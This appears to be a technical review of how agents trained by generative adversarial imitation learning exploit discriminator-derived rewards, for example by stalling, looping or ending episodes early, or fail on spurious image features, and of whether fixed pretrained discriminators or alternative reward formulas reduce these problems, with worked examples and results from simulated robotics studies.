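# Reward exploitation of learned discriminators in generative adversarial imitation learning, and whether fixed pretrained discriminators reduce it

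## How a discriminator becomes a reward in imitation learning

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the controller of a simulated robot, learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. The expert can be a person or another program. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) divide the methods that learn from an expert's recorded actions into two main groups. Behavioural cloning copies the expert's action in each recorded state. Adversarial methods descend from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon proposed in their 2016 paper of the same name.

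GAIL alternates between training two neural networks. The policy produces the agent's behaviour, and the discriminator learns to tell that behaviour from the expert's. A simple formula converts the discriminator's output into the agent's reward, so nobody has to write a reward by hand. However, the agent learns to maximise this reward, and behaviour that earns a high reward need not resemble the expert's. Agents trained this way sometimes perform worse than agents that merely copy the expert. As one remedy, researchers have tried training the discriminator, or a substitute for it, in advance and then holding it fixed. Whether this gives the agent less to exploit or more depends on how the agent affects the discriminator's output.

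### Copying the expert, and why errors compound

At each time step, the agent observes a state, such as the joint angles and speeds of a robot, and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The policy π gives each action a probability in each state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each step also yields a reward, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ just below 1. In imitation learning, the agent has expert trajectories instead of this reward. Each trajectory is a sequence of states and the actions the expert took in them.

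Behavioural cloning treats these trajectories as a supervised dataset. The network learns to predict the expert's action from the state. Training requires no interaction with the environment.

Supervised learning assumes that training and test inputs follow the same distribution. Imitation learning can break this assumption because a policy's own actions determine which states it meets next, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell pointed out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). For example, if a car learns from recordings of a careful driver who never drifted onto the verge, it has no examples of steering back from it. One small error takes the car slightly off the recorded path, where its predictions are worse, so further errors become more likely. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the episode's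 length.

Ross and colleagues offered a remedy, DAgger. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for the states the learner reached, and the learner trains again with these answers added to the dataset. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method. It requires the expert to remain available, but often there are only recordings.

### From copying actions to matching visits

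GAIL addresses the same problem for an agent that may practise in the environment but may ask the expert nothing further. It compares how often the agent and the expert do each thing. The quantity in question is the occupancy measure:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π)

The sum adds the discounted probability that the policy is in state s over all time steps, and the factor in front is the probability that it then takes action a. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns the result into a probability distribution over state-action pairs. Ho and Ermon rely on an earlier theorem that each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so an agent that matches the expert's occupancy measure has the expert's policy. The drifting car does not match the driver's occupancy measure, however well it predicts the driver's actions on the road, because it spends time on the verge and the driver does not.

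Inverse reinforcement learning, an older approach to imitation, searches for a reward function under which the expert does better than any other policy, then trains an agent on that reward. The search takes a lot of computation because many such algorithms run reinforcement learning in an inner loop. Ho and Ermon proved that the search and the training together amount to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's, where the penalty on reward functions determines what "close" means. Requiring an exact match is of little practical use, because a finite set of recordings leaves most state-action pairs with a count of zero, and an agent that matched the counts exactly could never enter a state that the expert happened not to visit. Ho and Ermon therefore chose a softer measure of closeness that a classifier can estimate. A classifier generalises from the recorded pairs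 to similar ones, which makes the method workable but also allows the classifier to give high scores to behaviour that no expert ever produced.

Let D(s, a) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. The GAIL objective is then

min over π, max over D: E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_agent[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

The discriminator raises the two expectations by assigning values near 1 to the expert's pairs and near 0 to the agent's. The policy lowers them by producing pairs that the discriminator cannot separate from the expert's. H(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures how random its choices are, and λ sets the weight of this term. With the best possible discriminator, the sum of the two expectations equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, apart from constants. This divergence is zero only when the two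 measures coincide. In the original paper, Ho and Ermon define D as the probability that a pair came from the agent, so D and 1 − D are swapped in their formulas. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) writes the objective with D as defined here.

### One round of training

Training starts from an arbitrary policy and an arbitrary discriminator and repeats four steps.

1. The agent runs its current policy in the environment and records the state-action pairs that result.
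2. The discriminator takes a gradient step that raises D on pairs from the expert trajectories and lowers it on the agent's new pairs.
3. A formula converts the discriminator's output on each of the agent's pairs into a reward. In GAIL this is r(s, a) = −log(1 − D(s, a)), which gives 0.11 where D is 0.1, 0.69 where D is 0.5 and 2.30 where D is 0.9.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase its expected return under this reward.

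For the last step, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. Each round, the discriminator compares the same expert trajectories with new ones from the agent. Some other formulas for converting the discriminator's output into a reward give the agent an incentive to prolong an episode or cut it short.

GAIL worked well in its first tests, on nine simulated control tasks ranging from balancing a pole to running with a humanoid body. Ho and Ermon scored the imitating policies by each task's true reward, which was not used to train them. On the humanoid, GAIL reached the expert's performance with every dataset size they tested, while cloning never passed 60% of it. The one exception was a task named Reacher, where cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL also needed about as much interaction with the simulator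 as reinforcement learning had needed to train the experts on the true reward.

This approach is still used. Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP) is a GAIL-style method that rewards simulated characters for moving like recorded human motion. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) builds on AMP with the same reward, −log(1 − D).

### What the best discriminator computes

GAIL takes its two-player game from generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing realistic images and other data. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, worked out the best discriminator against a fixed opponent, and the result carries over directly. Write p_E and p_agent for the two occupancy measures, scaled to probabilities, and consider a single state-action pair. Its contribution to the discriminator's objective is

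p_E log D + p_agent log(1 − D)

Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives p_E / D = p_agent / (1 − D), and therefore

D = p_E / (p_E + p_agent)

Putting this value into the reward formula gives

−log(1 − D) = log(1 + p_E / p_agent)

So the reward depends on a ratio. It is high for behaviour that the expert shows often and the agent rarely, and low for the reverse. The formula contains no information about the task. The discriminator's only examples of good behaviour are the expert trajectories, and its negative examples are whatever the agent has been doing. A good solution that the expert never used can therefore earn as little reward as a bad one.

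Where neither the expert nor the agent has been, both probabilities are zero and the formula is undefined. Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the discriminator does not need to be defined there. A neural network still outputs a number for these out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in its training data, but the number depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, list these regions among the reasons why adversarial imitation is hard to stabilise. While the discriminator keeps learning, the problem tends to correct itself, because an agent that finds a spuriously high reward in an unvisited region goes there and supplies the negative examples that bring the reward down. A fixed discriminator does not learn from those examples, so the high reward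 remains.

### A two-action example

Difficulties can also arise with actions that both the expert and the agent have taken, even when the discriminator is exactly right about them. Suppose there is one state and two actions. The expert chooses X 80% of the time and Y 20%, and the agent currently does the reverse. The best discriminator gives D(X) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8 and D(Y) = 0.2, so the rewards are 1.61 for X and 0.22 for Y.

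The agent's current policy receives an average reward of 0.50 per step. Matching the expert's proportions would raise this to 1.33, but always choosing X would raise it to 1.61, so the agent does best by always choosing X, which the expert does not do. More generally, expected return under a fixed reward is a sum of rewards weighted by the occupancy measure, so some deterministic policy is always optimal, and a stochastic expert can at best match its return.

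Retraining the discriminator restores the balance. The table follows the best discriminator, and the reward it yields, as the agent's share of X rises.

| Agent's share of X | D(X) | D(Y) | Reward for X | Reward for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1.10 |
| 100% | 0.44 | near 1 | 0.59 | very large |

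The reward favours X when the agent chooses X less than 80% of the time and Y when it chooses X more often than that. At exactly 80%, the agent gains nothing by changing its behaviour. An agent that always chooses X is therefore rewarded for moving back towards Y, which would not happen if the discriminator had stayed as it was in the top row. The alternation settles at the expert's behaviour, even though that behaviour is not the unique maximum of any reward in the table.

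The alternation settles there only if the policy changes in small steps. An agent that jumped to its best reply in every round would keep switching between all X and all Y. Goodfellow and colleagues proved convergence assuming that each update is small enough and that the discriminator reaches its optimum between updates. They also warned against training the generator (the counterpart of the policy) too far without updating the discriminator. Arenz and Neumann wrote that in imitation learning, the discriminator's reward is specific to the current policy and can quickly become invalid when the policy changes too greedily. On this view, the reward is valid only for policies close to the one that produced the discriminator's negative examples. Ho and Ermon likewise described the network as a "local cost function".

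### What counts as exploitation

Exploitation here means behaviour that raises the learned reward without coming closer to the expert's behaviour or to success at the task. An agent in the example does this on a small scale when it moves from 80% X to 100% X under the top row's discriminator, because its learned reward rises from 1.33 to 1.61 while it moves away from the expert's proportions. Exploitation can't be detected from the learned reward alone, since that reward also rises when imitation succeeds under a fixed reward. Detecting it requires another measurement, such as the task's true reward, a success rate or a direct comparison with the expert's movements.

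An agent can also fail because the discriminator's reward doesn't show it how to improve. Early in training, the agent's behaviour is often so unlike the expert's that the two sets of data do not overlap. The best discriminator then outputs 1 on all of the expert's data and 0 on all of the agent's, as *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) states formally. The reward is close to zero for everything the agent tries, so small improvements go unrewarded. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents to compare design choices in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021). They note that a discriminator that is too accurate makes the agent's training harder, and that researchers commonly add regularisation, which limits how sharply a network can fit its data. In their runs, regularisation mattered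 on the harder tasks but made little or no difference on the four easiest. When an agent fails this way, the learned reward stays low and flat, whereas under exploitation it climbs.

Ordinary training instability is a separate problem. Each network adapts to another that is also changing, so performance can swing or collapse even if the agent has not found any behaviour that scores well. Arenz and Neumann attribute this instability to formulating the problem as a search for a saddle point, where one network minimises the objective that the other maximises.

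In practice these failures occur together, and a poor final score is not enough to identify the cause. The distinction matters because fixing the discriminator in advance would affect each failure differently. It should remove the instability caused by alternating updates, since the reward no longer changes during training, but it does not help with a flat reward. It also removes the correction that the two-action example depends on, so it could reduce exploitation only if the fixed reward were better from the start.

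### Three things that "pretrained" can mean

The term "pretrained" covers several arrangements with quite different prospects. Pretraining the policy is separate from all of them. Ho and Ermon suggested starting GAIL from a cloned policy so that the agent needs less practice, but this does not change the discriminator.

A warm-started reward is a discriminator or reward that researchers train before the policy's reinforcement learning begins and keep updating afterwards. In the two-action example, the agent's first rewards would be those in the top row of the table instead of the arbitrary output of an untrained network. As in GAIL, later rounds would correct the reward as the agent's behavior changed, so the agent would still be optimizing a reward that keeps changing.

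A frozen discriminator is a classifier that has learned to separate expert from non-expert behaviour and then receives no updates while a new policy learns from it. Its usefulness as a reward depends on which non-expert behaviour it saw. If it is frozen in the top row of the table, it leads the agent to choose X every time. If it is frozen at the end of a perfect adversarial run, it is no better, because the agent then matches the expert and D is 0.5 everywhere. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) calls GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward for that reason. Actual runs are imperfect, so a discriminator frozen at the end of one will still separate some behaviour from the rest. But it has learned to separate the expert only from the agents of that run, and a new agent may well make mistakes that those agents never made.

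Researchers fit an expert-only reward to expert data alone, then keep it fixed. Score-Matching Motion Priors is a recent example. According to *ExpertGen* (2026), this method trains a diffusion model (a network that learns to remove artificial noise from data) on the expert's behaviour, freezes it, and bases the agent's reward on how accurately the model predicts noise added to the agent's behaviour. *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (2026) contrasts this design with its own reward, which it fits online by comparing the current policy with the demonstrations.

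An expert-only reward does not depend on p_agent, so unlike a discriminator's reward it does not become outdated as the agent changes, but maximising it can still produce the wrong policy. In the two-action example, the reward log p_E is −0.22 for X and −1.61 for Y, so an agent that maximises only this reward again chooses X every time. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, which is exactly the expert's 80% and 20%. Ho and Ermon proved more generally that inverse reinforcement learning without any penalty on the reward function yields a single fixed reward on which an entropy-seeking agent recovers the expert's occupancy measure. A fixed reward therefore does not have to fail. However, the proof assumes full knowledge of the expert's occupancy measure, and in their experiments they switched the entropy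 term off for every task except Reacher. An expert-only reward fitted to a finite set of recordings also has no negative examples, so its values outside the expert's data rest entirely on extrapolation.

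## Reward formulas that pay the agent for stalling or for ending early

The two-action example ignored episode length. In many tasks, the episode ends when the agent reaches a goal, falls over or crashes, and the agent collects no further reward. Whether it gains or loses by ending an episode therefore depends on the formula that converts D into a reward. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that an agent can exploit this formula even when the discriminator works properly.

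### Why the sign of the reward matters

GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is positive for every D between 0 and 1. Ending the episode forfeits further positive rewards, so the agent has a reason to keep going. A common alternative, log D, is negative over the same range. Each further step then lowers the agent's total reward, so it has a reason to end the episode, if necessary by crashing. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call these effects survival bias and termination bias.

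Take a discount factor of 0.99 and an expert that reaches its goal in 10 steps, with D = 0.9 at each. Under GAIL's formula, each step earns 2.30, and the discounted total is

2.30 · (1 − 0.99^10) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 22

An agent that hovers near the goal indefinitely, where D is only 0.5, earns 0.69 per step and collects

0.69 / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 69

The discriminator ranks the two correctly, since each of the expert's steps earns more than three times as much reward as a step spent hovering. But the hovering agent ends up with three times the expert's total. It overtakes the expert after about 40 steps, and hovering forever earns more than the expert at any D above 0.2. In general, stalling forever earns less than a 10-step expert only if each stalled step earns less than 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, of what an expert's step earns.

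With log D as the reward, the same expert collects about −1.0 and the hovering agent −69, so the reward no longer favors hovering. However, an agent that crashes on its first step, at D = 0.5, collects −0.69, which is more than the expert collects.

Retraining the discriminator corrected the agent in the two-action example, but Kostrikov and colleagues constructed a task where it does not. The task has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The best discriminator against this agent outputs 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes, 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, and 2/3 for the step to the goal. The rewards for these steps are 0, 0.69 and 1.10. (Kostrikov and colleagues print the last two as 0.3 and 0.477, the same values in base-10 logarithms.) The looping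 agent's return is 2.44 and the expert's is 1.78. The direct route would have the higher return only if the reward for the step to the goal were about 50 times the reward for the step from 1 to 2. With a reward of 0.69 for the step from 1 to 2, the discriminator's output D for the step to the goal would have to be within about 10^−15 of 1.

Orsini and colleagues point out that the link between these reward formulas and a divergence assumes that all episodes have the same length. When lengths vary, the formulas can reward stalling or ending early, despite the result that GAIL's objective is lowest when the agent matches the expert.

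### Measurements of the bias

To test how much the formula achieves by itself, Kostrikov and colleagues ran GAIL with an untrained discriminator on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. They fixed D at 0.5 for every state-action pair, so the agent received a reward of 0.69 for each step it stayed upright and learned nothing about the expert. It reached a return of around 1000, about a third of the expert's, and outperformed behavioural cloning. The comparison somewhat disadvantages cloning because the demonstrations contained only every 20th step, and Kostrikov and colleagues acknowledge that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it has full trajectories. Still, a good score on Hopper is weak evidence that an agent has learned anything from the demonstrations.

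The bias hurt performance on two tasks that a simulated Kuka robot arm had to finish quickly: reaching one of three blocks, and pushing one block next to another. With 600 human demonstrations and the reward −log(1 − D), the agent completely failed to recover the expert's policy. Discriminator-Actor-Critic, Kostrikov and colleagues' method, learned quickly from the same kind of data. Its main change is a learned reward for the end of the episode, but its pseudocode also uses a different reward formula, so the comparison may not show which change made the difference.

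Orsini and colleagues compared reward formulas on ten tasks. In five of them, longer episodes go with better behaviour, and there −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas. Its advantage disappeared once they, too, let the agent learn a reward for the end of the episode. They infer that the formula's bias towards longer episodes, more than imitation, had driven much of the learning.

The direction of the bias also varies between implementations of GAIL. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tasks in which the agent can either keep moving between two states or end the episode. Each step is worth +1 in the first task and −1 in the second. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on the first task and did worse than a random policy on the second. A third succeeded on the second task and failed on the first. Freire and colleagues warn that this can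 seriously confound evaluations on tasks where episode length varies.

### Learning a reward for the absorbing state

An absorbing state is one that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. Reinforcement learning conventionally gives this state a reward of zero, and imitation methods had adopted the zero, often implicitly. Kostrikov and colleagues instead add the absorbing state to the recorded data of both the expert and the agent, as a vector of zeros with one extra entry set to 1. The discriminator then learns a value of D for it as for any other state. If the last step of the episode is T, the return from that step becomes

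r(s_T, a_T) + Σ_{t>T} γ^(t−T) · r(absorbing state)

The sum equals γ/(1 − γ) times the learned reward, but computing it directly was much less stable in practice than letting the reinforcement learning algorithm estimate it from the added transitions.

If D is 0.5 in the absorbing state, the expert that finishes in 10 steps receives a further 0.99^10 · 69 ≈ 63, for a total of 85, compared with 69 for hovering. If the agent never finishes, only the expert's data contain the absorbing state, so D there rises towards 1 and the reward for finishing increases further.

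Learning a reward for the absorbing state only partly fixed the problem in Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent must land a spacecraft between two flags. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2020) trained agents on 10 human demonstrations. In the default game a crash ends the episode, which gives an agent with positive rewards a reason not to crash. GAIL scored 258 there, about the same as the human's 254, and cloning scored 100. When only a successful landing ended the episode, GAIL's score fell to −7. The learned absorbing-state reward raised it to 110, but the standard deviation across the 50 evaluation runs was 119, so the agent still landed unreliably.

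Jena and colleagues object for a different reason, that all endings lead to the same absorbing state. An agent that finishes by breaking the glass it was supposed to pick up therefore collects the same 63 as one that succeeds. If that sum makes up most of the return, the agent has little reason to prefer the right ending. They add that the method requires changing the environment, which users cannot always do.

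### Neutral rewards

Jena and colleagues instead proposed changing the formula to log D − log(1 − D), which is negative when D is below 0.5 and positive when D is above it. They call such a reward neutral. Fu and colleagues had already used the same formula in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. With this formula, the expert in the example above collects 21 and the hovering agent collects nothing.

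Their argument assumes an idealised discriminator that recognises the expert's action in every state. In the positive version, the expert's action earns R and any other action earns 0. An agent can follow the expert until the last step, then alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one. At a discount factor of 0.99, this loop is worth about 50 times as much as taking the last step, and it is the better choice at any discount factor above 0.618. If wrong actions earn −R instead, the loop is never the better choice.

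Jena and colleagues tested the formulas in five small grid worlds. In Empty, the agent walks to a goal, and in DoorKey it must first fetch a key and open a door. Episodes in these two worlds end only in success, while episodes in the other three can also end in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as a success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and in DistShift it must avoid lava. The table gives the success rates over 20 episodes from each of three training runs. The constant rewards come from fixing D at 0.5.

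| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant, positive | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant, negative | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Discriminator-Actor-Critic | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The positive reward clearly failed, since agents trained on it ran until the time limit. Agents trained on the constant negative reward solved Empty without any demonstrations, because reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode. In GoToDoor, the same reward led the agent to the nearest door, which is sometimes the red one. The ranking of the more successful methods is less certain. With three training runs, the neutral reward's lead over log D could be partly chance, and Jena and colleagues adapted the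 version of Discriminator-Actor-Critic in the table to a different kind of reinforcement learning algorithm.

A reward formula that can be positive or negative is neutral between stalling and ending early only if D falls on both sides of 0.5. Early in training, D is low for almost everything the agent does, so almost every step has a negative reward, such as −2.20 at D = 0.1. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents trained with this formula commonly learn to end episodes early to avoid the penalty, and they recommend learning a reward for the absorbing state with this formula too.

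More recent results support the same conclusion. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) compared reward formulas on simulated robots with a fixed episode length and on Minatar, a set of simplified Atari games where the length varies. The neutral reward did slightly better than GAIL's on the robots, but both it and log D did poorly on the games. Chirra and colleagues think this is probably because both rewards are mostly negative, so the agent gains by ending the game. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits the contrast between fixed and variable episode lengths.

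### Rewards without an upper limit

GAIL's reward also grows without bound as D approaches 1. It is 6.9 at D = 0.999 and 13.8 at D = 0.999999, so a small change in a confident discriminator's output can change the reward a lot. In *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) connect this to a failure of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. They ran three GAIL variants with deterministic policies and two with stochastic ones on three simulated robots, 11 times each. On average, more than 36% of the deterministic runs failed. All the stochastic runs converged, but about ten times more slowly than the successful deterministic ones.

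Their analysis treats a deterministic policy as a Gaussian distribution over actions whose covariance Σ shrinks to zero. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of each change to the policy, then contains the factor

Σ^−1 (a − h(s))

where a is the expert's action and h(s) is the agent's. If the two actions differ, this factor grows without limit as Σ shrinks. The agent also almost never takes the expert's action in that case, so the best discriminator assigns that action a D near 1. The measurements agree with this account: D on the expert's data came extremely close to 1 in several deterministic runs but never reached 1 in the stochastic ones.

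This is a training failure, not exploitation by the agent. The expert's actions receive the very high rewards, while the agent's rewards are close to zero from early on.

The remedy, CREDO, sets a ceiling of 5 on the reward, which −log(1 − D) reaches at D = 0.993. Wang and colleagues describe this as clipping the reward, but their pseudocode removes expert samples above the ceiling from the discriminator's next update, so that the discriminator does not become even more confident about them. They modified only one algorithm with CREDO. Fewer of its runs then failed, and its returns varied less. They also argue that the neutral reward is safer because it reaches any given ceiling at a higher D. It does, but at a ceiling of 5 the two values of D differ by less than 0.0001, which can hardly make it much safer.

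Orsini and colleagues found only small gains from clipping −log(1 − D), and none from clipping log D or the neutral reward. The two findings are compatible because Orsini and colleagues compared the 95th percentile of many configurations, which would barely change if clipping mainly helps runs that would otherwise fail.

A reward with a fixed range avoids the problem. In Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues' experiments on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, GAIL scored 1013 with its usual reward formula, while behavioural cloning scored 1752. GAIL scored 3413 when they used D itself, which cannot exceed 1, as the reward. The change made almost no difference on Hopper. It also leaves the reward's sign unchanged, and the bounded reward scored 4 on Lunar Lander when only a successful landing ended the episode.

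The bottom of the range matters for stalling. Chirra and colleagues found that near-random behaviour tends to have a log ratio, log(p_E / p_agent), of about −2. GAIL's formula pays 0.13 there, which is 18% of the 0.69 it pays when expert and agent visit a pair equally often. That is well above the 9.6% at which stalling becomes profitable against a 10-step expert. Using a language model to propose and recombine formulas, they arrived at

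0.5 · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1)

where x is the log ratio. This reward stays between 0 and 1, and at x = −2 it pays less than 1% of its value at x = 0. It clearly outperformed the older formulas on the Minatar games that they had kept out of the search. The advantage depends partly on the setup, since it beat GAIL's formula in only three of five ways of regularising the discriminator.

### Whether pretraining would remove the bias

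Pretraining changes the discriminator's estimates, but the survival and termination biases come from the reward formula applied to them. With a pretrained, frozen discriminator and the formula −log(1 − D), the agent still receives a positive reward at every step and none for ending the episode. The constant rewards in the table are equivalent to a frozen discriminator that has learned nothing, and the positive one fails in the same way as its co-trained counterpart. Better training is not enough to prevent this, since the idealised discriminator in Jena and colleagues' argument is fixed and never mistakes the expert's action, yet the agent still collects more reward by looping when the reward is positive.

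An expert-only reward can have the same defect. *Random Expert Distillation* (2019), an earlier paper by the four researchers behind the Lunar Lander experiments, proposed such a reward. It lies between 0 and 1, with a separate penalty on some tasks for episodes that end far from the expert's data. On Lunar Lander, an agent trained on this fixed reward scored 14 in the default game and −39 in a version where only the time limit ends an episode. Cloning scored 100 in both. Every episode in the second version has the same length, so the sign of the reward cannot explain the −39, and this fixed reward must have had other weaknesses as well.

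The fixed reward was more useful when combined with a co-trained discriminator. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues multiplied the two rewards, so the agent earns little wherever either is low. When only a successful landing ended the episode, the product scored 261, against −7 for GAIL alone and 110 for GAIL with a learned reward for the absorbing state. A reward trained in advance can therefore reduce what an agent earns by stalling in states or with actions unlike the expert's. But the product is never negative, and all the adversarial methods they tested, including this one, alternated during training between landing and partly hovering. To remove the incentive to stall, a fixed reward would also need a suitable value for the end of the episode, either learned from the demonstrations or written by hand.

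## Discriminators that judge the wrong features in robot manipulation

Even with a suitable reward formula, an agent can learn nothing useful if the discriminator relies on features irrelevant to the task. The risk is greater when a robot learns from camera images, because images show a lot besides the task. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms to lift and stack objects from human demonstrations. They found that GAIL's discriminator often distinguished the human's images from the agent's by details unrelated to how either handled the objects.

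### How an irrelevant detail becomes the reward

Żołna and colleagues call a feature task-irrelevant if it does not affect the unknown reward that the expert is maximising. If the task is to lift a red cube, the position of a blue cube beside it is irrelevant. GAIL's objective does not distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones, so any feature that separates the expert's images from the agent's helps the discriminator. Researchers call a task-irrelevant feature spurious if it separates the images in this way.

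Suppose the background in the expert's recordings looks slightly different from the background in the agent's. A discriminator that relies on this difference will classify held-out images correctly, so testing on them won't reveal the problem. It outputs a D near 0 for every frame from the agent, and the reward is close to zero whether or not the agent lifts the cube. The agent cannot change the background and nothing it does raises the reward, so this is not exploitation. Agents often face a similarly flat reward early in training, but in this case better behaviour does not end it.

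The discriminator can also memorise the demonstrations. Each task in these experiments had 100, each starting from a particular arrangement of objects. A large network can learn to recognise those arrangements and use them to tell the agent from the expert, even when both behave alike. Żołna and colleagues tested for this with 25 held-out demonstrations. A discriminator without their repair gave almost the maximum score to the training demonstrations but only about 0.25 to the held-out ones. Under GAIL's formula, a score of 0.25 yields a reward of 0.29, so even a person doing the task correctly would have earned little reward.

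The problem gets worse as the agent improves. While the agent is clumsy, the discriminator can distinguish it from the expert by its behaviour. Once the agent often lifts the cube, the discriminator can distinguish them only by irrelevant details.

### A constraint on the discriminator

The repair, called TRAIL after the paper's title, requires a set of frames in which little or no task behaviour is visible. Żołna and colleagues call this the invariant set. They mostly used the first 10 frames of every episode, and recordings of a random policy worked equally well. The discriminator must not classify these frames better than chance. To enforce this, they subtract the discriminator's usual objective on the invariant set:

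Σ [log D(s_E) + log(1 − D(s_A))] − λ Σ [log D(ŝ_E) + log(1 − D(ŝ_A))]

Here s_E and s_A are ordinary frames from the expert and the agent, and ŝ_E and ŝ_A are frames from the invariant set. The discriminator maximises the whole expression, with λ set to 1. The second sum counts only while accuracy on the invariant set is at least 50%. Otherwise the discriminator could increase the expression by learning to swap the expert and agent labels on those frames.

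Suppose a discriminator uses only the background and outputs 0.9 for every expert frame and 0.1 for every agent frame. For one pair of frames, its GAIL objective is 2 · log 0.9 = −0.21, which is much better than the −1.39 for outputting 0.5 everywhere. Under TRAIL, both discriminators score 0, because the background is just as visible in early frames and the two sums cancel. A discriminator that outputs 0.5 on early frames, and 0.9 or 0.1 on later ones depending on whether the cube is in the air, scores −0.21 + 1.39 = 1.18, so only the task-related feature improves the score.

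The constraint covers only the differences that appear in the invariant set. For example, if a human operator moves the arm less smoothly than the agent does, the first frames may not show it. Żołna and colleagues argue that an incomplete set always helps, but their evidence for this is experimental. On the two tasks they tested, using anywhere from 1 to 20 early frames worked well, and performance declined gradually beyond that.

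They also cut the agent's training episodes short, restarting once the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for 10 consecutive steps. This usually happens when the agent is succeeding, so the agent's data contain few successful frames and the discriminator can still use success to identify the expert.

### Lifting a cube with and without distractors

In the main comparison, an agent had to lift a red cube, either alone or with a blue and a green cube nearby. Each evaluation episode lasted 200 steps, and the agent scored one point for every step with the cube lifted. The adversarial methods did not train on this score.

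With the red cube alone, GAIL and behavioural cloning both performed satisfactorily. The two extra cubes barely affected cloning, which has no discriminator to mislead, but they reduced GAIL's performance to no better than cloning's. TRAIL did better than the human demonstrators. The table gives the best average score in the first 12 hours of training, for TRAIL and for GAIL with early stopping only. Augmentation means randomly distorting the discriminator's images, for example by cropping them or changing their brightness.

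| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube alone | GAIL with early stopping | about 165 | about 115 |
| Red cube alone | TRAIL | about 155 | about 165 |
| With two extra cubes | GAIL with early stopping | about 30 | about 5 |
| With two extra cubes | TRAIL | about 180 | about 10 |

With the extra cubes present, TRAIL needed both augmentation and the constraint. Żołna and colleagues also ran an experiment in which training episodes started from block positions copied from the demonstrations, so that the discriminator could not use the starting arrangement. From this comparison, they concluded that memorisation was a major cause of GAIL's decline.

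GAIL also failed to learn when the arm in the demonstrations looked different from the agent's. Cloning was unaffected, and TRAIL took longer than usual to overtake it. On harder tasks such as stacking and inserting blocks, cloning did poorly too, and TRAIL had the advantage even without added distractors.

Another experiment fixed only part of the discriminator. The network that processes images had fixed random weights, and only a small classifier on top of it was trained. This did reasonably well with the extra cubes. Combined with early stopping, it outperformed cloning, but it still overfitted and scored below TRAIL. Fixing the image network probably helps because it leaves the classifier less capacity to memorise.

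The other experiment gave every expert frame a reward of 1 and every agent frame a reward of 0, as a perfect discriminator would if it had learned only to recognise the source of an image. Agents still reached about half of TRAIL's score with the red cube alone, but scored below 5 with the extra cubes. The partial success was possible because the training data included the demonstrations, with their rewards of 1, so the agent could learn that states like the expert's are valuable. Moderate success on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that a discriminator judges behaviour. Similarly, a constant reward was enough for a fair score on Hopper.

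### The opposite failure of a fixed reward

A reward trained beforehand can err in the other direction and overrate bad behaviour. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) compared the two errors on the same simulated tasks. Its fixed reward was a network trained to predict the task's true reward from images. The training data were recordings of a policy at several stages of learning, from random movement to expert performance. Unlike the data for an expert-only reward, these recordings included failures, and their labels were numerical rewards instead of just two classes.

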